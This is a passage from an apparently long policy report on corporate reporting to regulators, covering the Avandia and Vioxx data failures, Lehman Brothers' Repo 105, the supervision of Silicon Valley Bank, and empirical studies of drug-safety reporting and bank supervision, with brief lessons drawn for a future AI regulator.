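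GSK called the omissions inadvertent. It had since sent a corrected report, and the inspectors had found nothing wrong with its handling of individual adverse events, according to GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline Confirms Receipt of FDA Warning Letter on Regulatory Reporting* (2008). In Vivo Blog (2008) also interpreted the FDA's letter as describing mistakes rather than deliberate concealment. The FDA complained that GSK "lacked appropriate knowledge of the studies", which raised the possibility of similar gaps in its reports on other drugs.

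The government nevertheless prosecuted GSK, which pleaded guilty in July 2012 to failing to report data on Avandia and was fined $242.6 million for that offence, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012). The unreported data included results from two studies that GSK had conducted because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. Prosecutors acknowledged that the FDA had received the data "in other forms".

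GSK's *GlaxoSmithKline concludes previously announced agreement in principle to resolve multiple investigations* describes the offence more narrowly, as a failure to include information about the "initiation or status" of certain studies. The company also paid $657 million, without admitting liability, to settle civil claims that it had misled doctors about Avandia's safety. The criminal fine was less than an average month's sales of Avandia in 2006, but the case established that a company can commit a crime by leaving data out of the required report, even if officials could have found them elsewhere.

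### RECORD and the decision of 2013

The final RECORD results in 2009 showed no overall increase in deaths or hospital stays from heart and circulatory problems, although heart failure roughly doubled. Critics distrusted the trial because patients and doctors knew who was taking Avandia, and this could have influenced which cases they reported. An FDA reviewer went through patients' files and found errors that he thought favoured the drug. In September 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia mainly to patients whom other drugs did not help enough, and European regulators suspended its sale.

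The FDA also required GSK to pay for an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reviewed the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and their results closely matched the original ones. In mid-2013 an FDA advisory panel supported easing the restrictions, according to the Corporate Research Project's *GlaxoSmithKline*. In November the agency decided to lift most of them after concluding that the trial did not show a higher risk of heart attack with Avandia than with standard diabetes drugs.

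The Duke team estimated a 13% increase in heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 59% increase. That range includes Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43% increase, so it does not prove them wrong, but it also includes no effect. The true risk may well be smaller than the 2007 headlines suggested. Early publication can therefore lead patients to abandon a useful drug because of a danger that later looks doubtful. The FDA had warned Congress that people who switched to other drugs might control their diabetes less well, and that those drugs had risks of their own.

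GSK had a duty to report the missing studies whether or not Avandia was dangerous. The FDA needed them to judge the drug's safety, and they would have been just as useful if they had shown that it was safe.

### Withheld, late or hard to see

Companies can leave a regulator badly informed in several ways, and the remedies differ. GSK failed to report nine studies, apparently by accident. An inspection or a public list of trials can reveal such studies. Penalties for deliberate lies would have done little to prevent the omission, because the company had lost track of its own research.

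The FDA heard about the first result of GSK's pooled analysis in October 2005 but did not receive the updated analysis until ten months later. A deadline can shorten such delays, as the 15-day rule for safety reports during drug trials is meant to do. But the FDA, which had no deadline of its own, then spent another nine months considering the analysis without telling doctors.

The FDA received Merck's report on the Alzheimer's trials, and its death counts may have been accurate under the rules Merck had chosen, but those rules made the danger hard to see. A deadline or an inspection for missing studies would not have exposed this problem. The FDA could have required Merck to report deaths by the method in its original plan and to explain any other method it used. The FDA could also have repeated the calculation, as Kronmal later did, but only if it had the patient data and someone with time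 to analyse them.

### What the 2007 law changed

Researchers were able to check both drugs largely by luck. The FDA posted the VIGOR data because it was holding a public meeting, and GSK's results were online because New York had sued the company over its antidepressant Paxil. Congress made such access more routine in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which took effect in October 2007. According to Psaty and Kronmal, the law requires companies to register trials beyond Phase 1 and submit the findings to a public database. Registration makes it harder for a study to disappear. Merck, for example, never published the details of its third Alzheimer's trial, which had enrolled 758 people.

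The act also let the FDA order companies to study the safety of drugs already on sale and to change their labels. Before then, it usually had to negotiate, as it did for many months over the Vioxx label.

The public database contains summaries, not individual patients' records, so researchers can repeat Nissen and Wolski's analysis but face the same limitations. Until new rules took effect in 2017, companies did not have to include a table of deaths from all causes, the figure that had caused such concern inside Merck in April 2001.

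## Case investigation: Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

In the year before it filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the American investment bank Lehman Brothers used a device called Repo 105 to look less indebted on the reporting dates for its published accounts. It chose a flattering way to count its debts, much as Merck had with the deaths in its Vioxx trials. Most of what the public knows about Repo 105 comes from Anton Valukas, the examiner in the bankruptcy case, whose team interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages of documents.

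### How a loan became a sale

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or "repo", a firm borrows cash for a short time and hands over securities as collateral. Suppose Lehman needed $100. It would give a lender government bonds worth about $102, take the cash, and agree to buy the bonds back a few days later for $100 plus interest. Accountants treat this as a loan, so the bonds stay on Lehman's balance sheet, and Lehman adds $100 in cash and a $100 debt.

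In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash it received. (It also had a version for shares, Repo 108, which the totals below include.) Lehman offered the extra collateral, which lenders did not usually ask for, because of an accounting rule. Under that rule, a firm still controls the securities it has handed over if it holds enough cash to buy replacements for nearly all of them. Lehman reasoned that $100 would not buy $105 of bonds, so it had given up control and could record a sale. It recorded a $5 asset for its right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100, but no debt.

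The rule also required a sale in the legal sense. Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to certify that the deals were sales, but the London firm Linklaters did so under English law. Lehman's American businesses therefore sent their bonds to its London subsidiary, which carried out the deals.

Recording a sale did not shrink the balance sheet by itself, because cash took the place of the bonds. Lehman then used the cash to repay other debts. Seven to ten days after the original deal, when the new quarter had begun, it borrowed again, bought the bonds back and returned them to its books. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, illustrates the effect with a simplified Lehman that has $27 billion of shareholders' equity:

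| Step | Total assets | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $800 billion | 17 |
| Borrow $50 billion through ordinary repos | $850 billion | 19 |
| Repay other debts with that cash | $800 billion | 17 |
| Or raise $50 billion through Repo 105 | $800 billion | 17 |
| Repay other debts with that cash | $750 billion | 15 |

### The effect on the published figures

Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its equity, the money its shareholders have at stake. At a leverage of 20, a 5% fall in the value of the assets eliminates that equity. Lehman preferred "net leverage", which leaves out some assets, such as securities it held as collateral for loans to others, and divides the rest by its tangible equity.

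By the second half of 2007, investors were pressing investment banks to reduce their leverage, and Lehman feared that rating agencies would downgrade it. Its use of Repo 105 grew:

| Quarter ended | Removed by Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

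The two ratios for May imply that Lehman had roughly $28 billion of tangible equity. Dividing net assets of about $340 billion by $28 billion gives the published ratio of 12.1. Adding back the missing $50 billion raises net assets to about $390 billion and the ratio to 13.9.

Lehman's own threshold for reopening closed accounts was an error that moved net leverage by 0.1. Repo 105 lowered reported net leverage by 1.7 to 1.9, which made Lehman look safer in every quarter than it was. But it did not create the improvement between February and May, since net leverage would have fallen by about as much without it.

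Valukas found no convincing business reason for these deals. They cost more than ordinary repos, and Lehman could have borrowed against the same securities on ordinary terms from largely the same lenders. Lehman's employees wrote frankly about the purpose in their emails. Bart McDade, who became president in June 2008, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on" and pushed to cut it back. Martin Kelly, the financial controller, warned two successive chief financial officers that the deals had no substance and could damage Lehman's reputation if the public found out.

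Lehman did not mention Repo 105 in its public filings, which stated that the bank treated repos as loans. Its directors and the three main rating agencies did not know about Repo 105. An analyst at Standard & Poor's told Valukas that her agency tracked Lehman's leverage only at quarter-end, so it saw the figures only when they looked best.

### A supervisor that firms could leave

A 1999 law had left no agency with statutory power over the parent companies of the big investment banks, according to Valukas's report (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Lehman* (2010)). The Federal Reserve did not supervise Lehman because Lehman owned no commercial bank, the Fed's chairman told Congress (Bernanke (2010), in *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*).

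The SEC tried to fill the gap in 2004 with a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme. Lehman, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined, largely because the European Union planned to supervise global financial groups that had no equivalent supervisor at home. Members had to report regularly to the SEC on their capital and risks and maintain a system for controlling those risks. If a firm broke its commitments, the SEC could impose further conditions, but the firm could also leave.

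Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme eleven days after Lehman's bankruptcy. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's mandate. By then the programme had no firms left to supervise, as SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* notes.

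Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A firm that left the program would have faced European supervision instead, so the SEC had more leverage over its members than the word "voluntary" suggests. Cox had told the Senate in February 2008 that the SEC could act quickly if it saw weakness at one of these firms. His successor, Mary Schapiro, also blamed poor management and too few staff, according to Courthouse News' *Collapse of Lehman Bros. Examined*. The SEC could have questioned Lehman without a stronger mandate, though one would have helped it to give orders.

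### What officials inside the building knew

After Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed staff inside Lehman. Up to a dozen officials worked there at a time, with access to all of Lehman's books and records, according to RealClearMarkets' *At Lehman, Watchdogs Saw It All* (2010).

None of the SEC or New York Fed officials Valukas asked about Repo 105 recalled knowing about it. Kelly met both agencies regularly and never brought it up. But Valukas found no evidence that Lehman had withheld anything an agency requested. From April 2008, Lehman's senior managers received a daily balance-sheet report with a column headed "Repo 105". An official who had asked to see that report, or asked which deals Lehman kept off its balance sheet, would probably have discovered the practice. Valukas thought the question about off-balance-sheet deals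 was an obvious one after the scandal at Enron, an energy company that had used such deals to hide debts.

An open-ended duty to inform, like Britain's, would have put the burden on Lehman instead. Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, told Valukas that Repo 105 would have been "a huge issue" at a bank the New York Fed supervised. The SEC might have done less with the information. Matthew Eichner, who worked on the SEC's programme, said its monitors put little weight on leverage figures for such complicated firms, so learning about Repo 105 would not have convinced them that something was badly wrong.

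Officials did know about other problems, including some that contributed more to Lehman's collapse than Repo 105 did. Lehman had assured the SEC that it could not exceed its overall risk limit "under any circumstances". In October 2007 the SEC learned that Lehman was more than 20% over the limit, which Lehman had recently raised. Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* that the SEC asked only whether the right people at Lehman had heard about the breach. Lehman later ended the breach by raising the limit again.

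The SEC also knew that Lehman's stress tests, which estimate losses in a crisis, left out its commercial property. The results Lehman shared showed losses under $4 billion in every scenario. When Lehman tried including the omitted assets, one scenario produced a loss of $13.4 billion.

The two agencies also kept information from each other. Lehman publicly reported a "liquidity pool", the cash and easily sold assets it could use to pay its debts at short notice. In June 2008 Lehman deposited $2 billion with Citibank, which wanted reassurance before it would keep processing Lehman's trades, and pledged $5 billion of assets to JPMorgan. Lehman could not easily get either back, but it counted nearly all of the $7 billion in its pool of about $40 billion.

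The SEC knew about the Citibank deposit in June and thought Lehman should not count it in its liquidity pool, but did not tell the New York Fed, which found out in late August. The New York Fed knew about the JPMorgan pledge by July and realised by August 20 that Lehman was counting the pledged assets, but did not tell the SEC. The SEC had not asked Lehman whether there were other deposits like Citibank's. It learned on September 12, three days before the bankruptcy, that the JPMorgan assets were in the pool. Lehman had announced a pool of about $41 billion on September 10, but by September 12 it could readily turn less than $2 billion of the pool into cash.

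The chairmen of the SEC and the Federal Reserve had personally negotiated a memorandum of understanding on sharing information, but their staff did not follow it through. The SEC refused to hand over its analyses of the investment banks' liquidity because they were still drafts, and the New York Fed shared only what the SEC specifically requested. Secrecy laws and distance cannot explain much of the failure, because both agencies were in the same country and watched Lehman from the same offices.

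### Matthew Lee's warning

On May 16, 2008, Matthew Lee, the senior vice president responsible for Lehman's global balance sheet, wrote to senior managers about possible breaches of the firm's ethics code. He alleged, among other things, that Lehman had tens of billions of dollars in balances that nobody could substantiate and that it did not value its hard-to-sell assets realistically. He did not mention Repo 105 in the letter.

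Lehman brought in its auditor, Ernst & Young, to help investigate. The chairman of the board's audit committee wanted the investigators to pursue every allegation Lee made, including any new ones. Two of the auditors, William Schlich and Hillary Hansen, interviewed Lee on June 12. According to Hansen's notes, Lee told them Lehman had moved $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the quarter and brought it back days later.

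Ernst & Young already knew about Repo 105. It had discussed the accounting policy with Lehman and accepted it in principle, but it had not examined how much Lehman used it. Lee told the auditors the amount, and he was right to within 1%. Hansen asked a Lehman executive about the figure. The executive said he knew nothing about it, and the auditors did not pursue it further. They spoke to the audit committee the next day and attended two more of its meetings in July, but did not mention the allegation. On July 10 Ernst & Young signed its review of the quarter's accounts, which reported the net leverage ratio of 12.1.

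Schlich told Valukas that he did not remember Lee mentioning Repo 105, though he did not dispute Hansen's notes. The audit committee's chairman said he would have expected to hear about it. Lee raised the matter with people who could have acted on it, but the directors and regulators still did not find out, which shows a limit of internal reporting.

### The defence and the legal claims

Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive until the bankruptcy, told Congress in 2010 that he had known nothing about Repo 105 until Valukas's report came out. McDade, however, remembered going through the quarterly amounts with Fuld in June 2008. Fuld also argued that the deals complied with accounting rules and that Ernst & Young had supported Lehman's approach, according to the accounting news site Going Concern. He added, correctly, that Lehman had not used the deals to hide toxic mortgages. Nearly all the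 securities were easy to sell, and most were government bonds (Fuld).

This defence is stronger than the emails suggest. Valukas did not decide whether the accounting was permitted, and swapping government bonds for cash for a week does not make a firm much more dangerous. But swapping the bonds let Lehman keep assets that it could not sell without large losses. An internal paper from February 2007 recommended more Repo 105 on the grounds that selling property and subprime loans before the end of the quarter would be costly and hurt Lehman's reputation, whereas Repo 105 would protect its leverage ratios.

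Valukas also explained that following each accounting rule is not a complete defence in American law. Courts have held that accounts must give a fair picture as a whole, and a company must add any information readers need to avoid being misled. Even if the reported ratio of 12.1 satisfied the accounting rule, it was misleading without a note that Lehman had sold $50 billion of bonds and promised to buy them back within days. A regulator that receives only a ratio at the end of each quarter cannot detect such deals. It would need daily or average figures, or a rule requiring the company to disclose any deal whose main purpose is to change the ratio.

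Valukas concluded that the evidence was enough to support claims against Fuld and three former chief financial officers, Chris O'Meara, Erin Callan and Ian Lowitt, for breaching their duties to the company, and against Ernst & Young for malpractice. These claims were "colorable", meaning strong enough to bring before a court, but they were not findings of liability. He found no colorable claims over Lehman's risky property investments, which did far more damage, because the managers had honestly expected them to make money.

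### Silicon Valley Bank: many findings, little action

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the legal powers that the SEC lacked, and they identified many of the bank's weaknesses long before it failed. The bank served technology companies, and most of their deposits exceeded the insurance limit. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their money. On March 9, 2023, they took out more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

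The review that the Federal Reserve (2023) published seven weeks later is unusually revealing. It came with more than two dozen confidential documents, such as supervisory letters and examination results, according to the credit union group CCUL. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve describes how slowly supervisors acted on what they knew:

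- **Interest rates.** The bank had broken its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. Examiners noted weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but only as advice. They issued a formal finding in November 2022 and planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed first.
- **Cash.** In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed its liquidity, and still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They had given it a satisfactory rating that July, and some staff wondered whether it was reasonable to change it so soon. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests. Supervisors treated this as an operational matter, although it broke a regulation and should have led to a demand for immediate action.
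- **Management.** Supervisors rated the bank's management satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 while repeatedly criticising its risk controls. They first downgraded the bank in August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they had not delivered when the bank closed.

Lehman raised its risk limits when it exceeded them. Silicon Valley Bank did much the same in April 2022, when it changed the assumptions in its model instead of reducing the risk. Supervisors could see the breach in both cases.

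The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work. It partly blamed an earlier shift towards lighter supervision, which its new leadership had reasons to criticise. But the dates are hard to dispute, and the Fed's inspector general later investigated and reached similar conclusions. Supervisors also did not understand everything they saw. They did not regard interest rates as a serious risk to the bank until late 2022, and one of their standard measures made the bank's deposits look stable.

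Even so, more reporting by the bank would have done little to shorten the delays. Supervisors already had enough information to write 31 findings, but they kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus among themselves while the bank weakened. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific. Earlier action might not have saved the bank, just as Valukas doubted that any single step would have saved Lehman. But a deadline for supervisors to either escalate an unresolved finding or explain in writing why they had not would at least have forced a decision while it could still make a difference.

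## Statistical studies of how well reporting works

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors wrote 31 findings and still acted too slowly, but one bank cannot show how often supervision works. Researchers have tried to measure how often it works across many banks, nuclear plants and drug companies. Lateness is easiest to measure, because drug companies must date their safety reports.

### Late reports of serious drug reactions

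Once a drug is on sale, its maker has 15 days to forward to the FDA any report of a serious reaction that the label does not mention. During a clinical trial the maker would first have to decide whether the drug was to blame, but that is not required here. In 2015 Paul Ma of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues checked how often companies met this deadline. Of the 1,613,079 reports they used from the FDA's database, covering January 2004 to June 2014, 9.94% had arrived late, according to Healio (2015). About a quarter of the late reports, 40,464, involved a death.

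Companies were slower to report deaths than other reactions. Andrews (2015), in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, gives the breakdown:

| Time taken to reach the FDA | Reports without a death | Reports with a death |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 90 days | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| More than 90 days | 4% | Almost 6% |

The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the patient's age, sex, weight and number of other drugs taken, who had reported the reaction, and whether the company filed on paper. Ma's team acknowledged that companies may spend longer verifying a death, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, but the rules give them no extra time to do so. Verification is also a poor explanation for a delay of more than three months, though it might explain a few weeks.

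The true share of late reports is probably higher than 10%, because the companies themselves supply the date on which they first heard of a reaction. A company can also avoid the deadline by classing a reaction as less than serious. Andrews notes that the FDA has sent warning letters about both practices. The database also doesn't show which reports companies failed to send.

Ma's team suggested that patients and doctors report directly to the FDA. In 2013 only about 30,000 of 640,000 reports reached the agency that way. Direct reporting would stop companies from delaying reports, but it would not shorten the time before anyone reports a reaction, which seems to be much longer than 15 days. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the interval from the start of a reaction to the FDA's receipt of the report. For three drugs whose reactions were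 not yet known, the median ranged from 173 to 328 days. After the FDA issued a warning, the median fell to 16 days for the antibiotic telithromycin, 57 for the anti-smoking drug varenicline and 87 for the diabetes drug exenatide. The sample is small, but doctors apparently report much faster once they know what to look for.

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. This is mostly because doctors and patients don't report reactions, so a company could meet every deadline and the FDA would still learn of only a small part of the harm. Reports of serious reactions to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than prescriptions, but some of that rise may reflect better reporting.

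### Urgent reports that tell officials little

Reports that arrive on time can also be uninformative. In 2016 John Jarow and colleagues at the FDA published an audit of the urgent safety reports that companies send during trials of cancer drugs. They judged only 22 of 160 randomly sampled reports, about one in seven, to be informative. Most of the rest described events that a reader could not connect to the drug from a single case.

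A company has a reason to send too many reports, since it can get into trouble for omitting one but rarely for sending an unnecessary one. Each report also goes to every doctor testing the drug, which creates work for hospitals as well as the FDA. *Clinical Trial Electronic Portals for Expedited Safety Reporting* (Perez, Finnigan and colleagues, 2016) describes the growing use of websites that deliver these reports to trial staff. A website can reduce the paperwork, but someone still has to decide which reports matter.

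One in seven is not a terrible rate for a warning system, and a much smaller share of the NRC's telephone notices lead to an inspection. But a single report from a drug trial is harder to interpret, because one patient's heart attack may have nothing to do with the drug, while a reactor trip is a definite event. A better approach for trials is probably to compare groups of patients more often and report fewer single cases.

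The audit is limited because FDA staff decided which reports were informative and looked only at cancer trials, where patients are often so ill that serious events are common whatever they take. The proportion of informative reports could be quite different in a trial of a vaccine for healthy adults.

### Do examiners know more than investors?

The evidence is mixed on whether bank examiners judge a bank's condition better than investors do, even though examiners see loan files and internal memos that investors do not.

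Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, compared supervisors' confidential ratings of 184 large bank holding companies between 1989 and 1992 with share prices, bond ratings and other market indicators. They tested whether past changes in one assessment helped to predict later changes in another, beyond what the other's own history predicted. Supervisory ratings and bond ratings each helped to predict the other. Past supervisory ratings explained an additional 4.1% of the variation in bond ratings but only 1.6% of the variation in measures such as share returns. This makes sense because supervisors and bondholders both care mainly about whether the bank will fail, while shareholders also care about how much it might earn.

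Supervisors did worse at predicting a bank's future performance. Their ratings were generally less accurate than the stock or bond market, except after a recent on-site inspection. A 1998 draft by Berger and colleagues had called the ratings "much less accurate overall". The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, since market prices change every day and a rating may be more than a year old, but a regulator that relies on old ratings is still using outdated information.

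A stricter test is whether examiners learn anything that is not already in a bank's published accounts. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, approached this in three steps:

1. They used 3,992 examinations of 1,079 national banks to predict each bank's confidential rating from public figures, such as its size, profits, debts and bad loans. The most likely rating under their model matched the actual one 79% of the time.
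2. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiners' private information. If the accounts pointed to a rating of 2.3 and the examiners gave a 3, the extra 0.7 counted as bad news, since higher scores are worse.
3. They tested whether this private information predicted changes in the extra interest that investors demanded on the risky debt of 61 parent companies.

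Bad news no more than about four months old helped to forecast the interest premium up to nine months ahead. In the quarterly analysis, a typical increase in bad news went with a rise in the premium of about 0.28 percentage points, or 13% for the average company. Good news had no reliable effect, presumably because managers had already told investors about it.

This is fairly good evidence that inspection uncovers things that banks would rather not publicise. But the "private information" in this method is whatever the model could not explain, so it could include public facts that the researchers left out, or mistakes by examiners. The researchers tried adding bond ratings and share valuations to the model, which made little difference. Investors may also have learned the bad news through leaks or because examiners forced the bank to write off loans, so the study doesn't show that investors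 would have found it on their own nine months later.

The interpretation also changed. The 1998 draft found almost no sign that investors priced in what supervisors would do about the bad news. The published version, DeYoung's *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001), reports that investors did. Both versions find that examinations produce new information, and that finding seems more dependable.

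The two research teams also agree that the information becomes less useful with age. DeYoung and colleagues cite work by Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther, who found that ratings less than six months old predicted financial distress better than published ratios, while older ratings predicted it less well than the ratios. An AI model can change a great deal in six months, so a confidential assessment of a developer might lose its value at least as quickly.

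### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Knowing about a problem is useful only if someone acts on it. The effect of supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on banks that already worry them. Simply comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would make supervision look harmful, just as comparing hospital patients with everyone else would make hospitals look dangerous.

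Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used differences in supervisory attention that are unrelated to a bank's own risks. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts, whose boundaries have hardly changed since they were drawn a century ago. Each district's staff pay special attention to its largest banks. A bank with $20 billion of assets might therefore be among the five largest in one district but only tenth or eleventh in another, where it would get less attention.

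According to supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014, top-ranked banks received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and confidential ratings would predict. Hirtle and colleagues matched each top-ranked bank with two similar banks in other districts and compared their results from 1991 to 2014.

At the banks that received more attention from supervisors, the share of bad loans was about 25% lower, though this difference was only marginally statistically significant. Their profits varied less from quarter to quarter, with a standard deviation about 60% of the other banks'. The gap was widest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The closely supervised banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The researchers estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

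This is the best evidence here that supervision does some good, and the lack of any visible downside is striking. But being one of the most important banks in a region might itself make a bank more careful, for example because it has loyal customers to lose. The researchers tried to allow for this but concede that they cannot rule it out. They also could not study failures directly, because too few of the matched banks failed.

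The study also does not isolate the effect of reporting. Its records of supervisory hours do not separate time spent reading a bank's data, questioning its managers or pressing them to fix something. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, or spread good practice from one bank to another. If so, a regulator that merely received reports might achieve much less than full supervision appears to.

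### The same bank under different examiners

The quality of supervision also depends on who does it. Many American banks have a state charter, and under a 1994 law federal and state examiners take turns inspecting them every 12 or 18 months. A bank cannot choose which examiner comes next, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the confidential ratings that federal and state examiners gave state-chartered banks, which made up about 80% of American commercial banks by number and 38% by assets during the period studied. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The two differed most in their ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

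In their 2013 draft, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks themselves also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits when a federal examiner was in charge. Because a change of examiner does not make borrowers stop paying, the tougher examiner probably made the bank admit that some loans had already gone bad. A company's report to a regulator therefore depends partly on who will check it. Some of the changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks prepared for them.

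States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay the government's emergency support after the financial crisis. Lenient ratings may have made banks slower to fix their problems, but weak local economies could have caused both the leniency and the failures. The published abstract states only that inconsistency "may" harm regulation, which fits the evidence better than the draft's claim that it does.

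Local unemployment mattered most among the reasons the study examined for examiners' leniency. State examiners seem to go easier on banks when local jobs are at stake. They also had fewer staff and less money. The study found no support for the popular theory that examiners are lenient because they hope to work for a bank later. Banning an AI regulator's officials from taking industry jobs would not stop them from worrying about the local economy or help the regulator hire enough experts.

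Nuclear inspectors also differ. The economist Jonathan Feinstein studied this in 1989 by separating two things that the NRC's records combine: how often plants break the rules, and how often inspectors notice. The chance that an inspection records a violation is

*P*(recorded) = *P*(violation) × *P*(detected, if there is a violation)

Suppose that one inspector records violations on 40% of visits and another on 20%, at plants that are equally well run. The second inspector must be missing at least half of the violations. The first may be missing some too, so the true rate is at least 40%. Feinstein estimated the probability that a plant commits a violation together with the probability that an inspector detects it, using differences between inspectors to help distinguish a clean plant from a poor inspection. Feinstein found that inspectors varied considerably in what they detected.

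His method assumes that the NRC doesn't assign inspectors based on how well plants are run. If it sends its best inspectors to the worst-run plants, those inspectors will seem even better at finding violations than they are. The data are also some 40 years old, but the basic problem affects any count of violations, because a low number can mean that companies are behaving well or that nobody is looking very hard.

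The number of enforcement actions against banks can change because regulators become more or less willing to act, as well as because banks' conduct changes. The three federal banking agencies took an average of 341 enforcement actions a year from 2017 to 2019, but only 263 a year from 2023 to 2025, according to a count by Brookings researchers reported in Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42, while the OCC's rose from 91 to 95. A change in the Federal Reserve's willingness to act is a likelier explanation than a large improvement at its banks and none at the OCC's, though the totals alone cannot prove it.

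### When enforcement orders became public

Until 1989, American bank regulators generally kept even their formal orders secret. In 1985 the FDIC proposed publishing them, and only 57 of the 768 comments were in favour. Banks warned that publication could cause runs. Congress required publication in August 1989, after a wave of failures among savings institutions.

Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared regulators' behaviour before and after the change. The FDIC and the National Archives did not provide the secret orders in response to several freedom of information requests, so the researchers looked for orders that regulators had issued in secret but ended after 1989, when notices ending orders were public. They later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the archives.

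Bank regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner, once the public could see what they did. They also relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could see, such as bad loans. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* reports that a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with few (at the 25th) before the change, and 1.75 times as likely afterwards. Regulators may have stopped ignoring obvious problems, or they may have become less willing to act on private information that they could not easily defend in public.

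The orders became 46% longer, contained more standard wording, and took an estimated 5.5 more years of education to understand. Publicity seems to have produced more action but not clearer explanations.

Banks also lost deposits when their orders were made public. In a 2019 draft, Kleymenova and Tomy estimated the decline at 3.2% to 7% relative to the years of secrecy. In the 2021 version, they reported that deposits above the insurance limit fell too, especially when newspapers covered the order. These losses are much smaller than those in a bank run. The affected banks improved their capital and the quality of their loans, but they were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that had received secret orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner. Faster failure is not necessarily bad, because closing a bank early when it is going to fail anyway can save the insurance fund a good deal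 of money.

The main weakness is that the researchers could not see every secret order. Any order that began and ended before August 1989 was likely to be missing, which would make the earlier regulators look less active than they were. The same law also changed much else about banking, and it came during a crisis. Hirtle and Kovner warn in a survey of research on supervision that the effect of disclosure is hard to separate from other such changes.

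After 1989, regulators were 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with higher newspaper circulation, and they intervened 31% faster there. Missing records and national reforms should have affected all counties in roughly the same way, so publicity probably had an effect of its own.

### Why famous failures give a different impression

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* examined 15 drugs and a medical device with very serious side effects. It found that regulators had overlooked dangers or manufacturers had hidden them for the device and ten of the drugs, including Vioxx and Avandia. The researchers chose products that had already caused serious harm, so two-thirds is not an estimate for drugs in general. Individual cases such as Vioxx, Avandia and Davis-Besse also can't show whether companies routinely mislead regulators. Ma's team looked at all the urgent reports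 in the database and found that about 90% were on time.

Their finding is less reassuring than it looks, though, because a regulator could receive nearly everything on time and still lack the one result it needed. The nine Avandia studies that GSK failed to disclose would not have counted as late reports, because Ma's database contained only individual reactions that companies eventually reported. Companies were also slowest to report deaths, the reports that matter most.

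The failures also encourage officials to demand more reports. The cancer-trial audit suggests that more reports can make things worse if nobody has time to sort them, and one more would probably have done little good at Davis-Besse.

Bank examiners look more effective in the statistical studies than in the investigations. On average they find bad news early, and banks that get more of their attention take fewer risks. But the largest bank that Hirtle and colleagues could match had just under $100 billion in assets, because the very largest banks had no comparable peers. Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion when it failed. The few companies at the frontier of AI would be just as hard to match, so the favourable average results may be least informative about the kind of firm an AI regulator would supervise.

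## Economic models of self-reporting and secrecy

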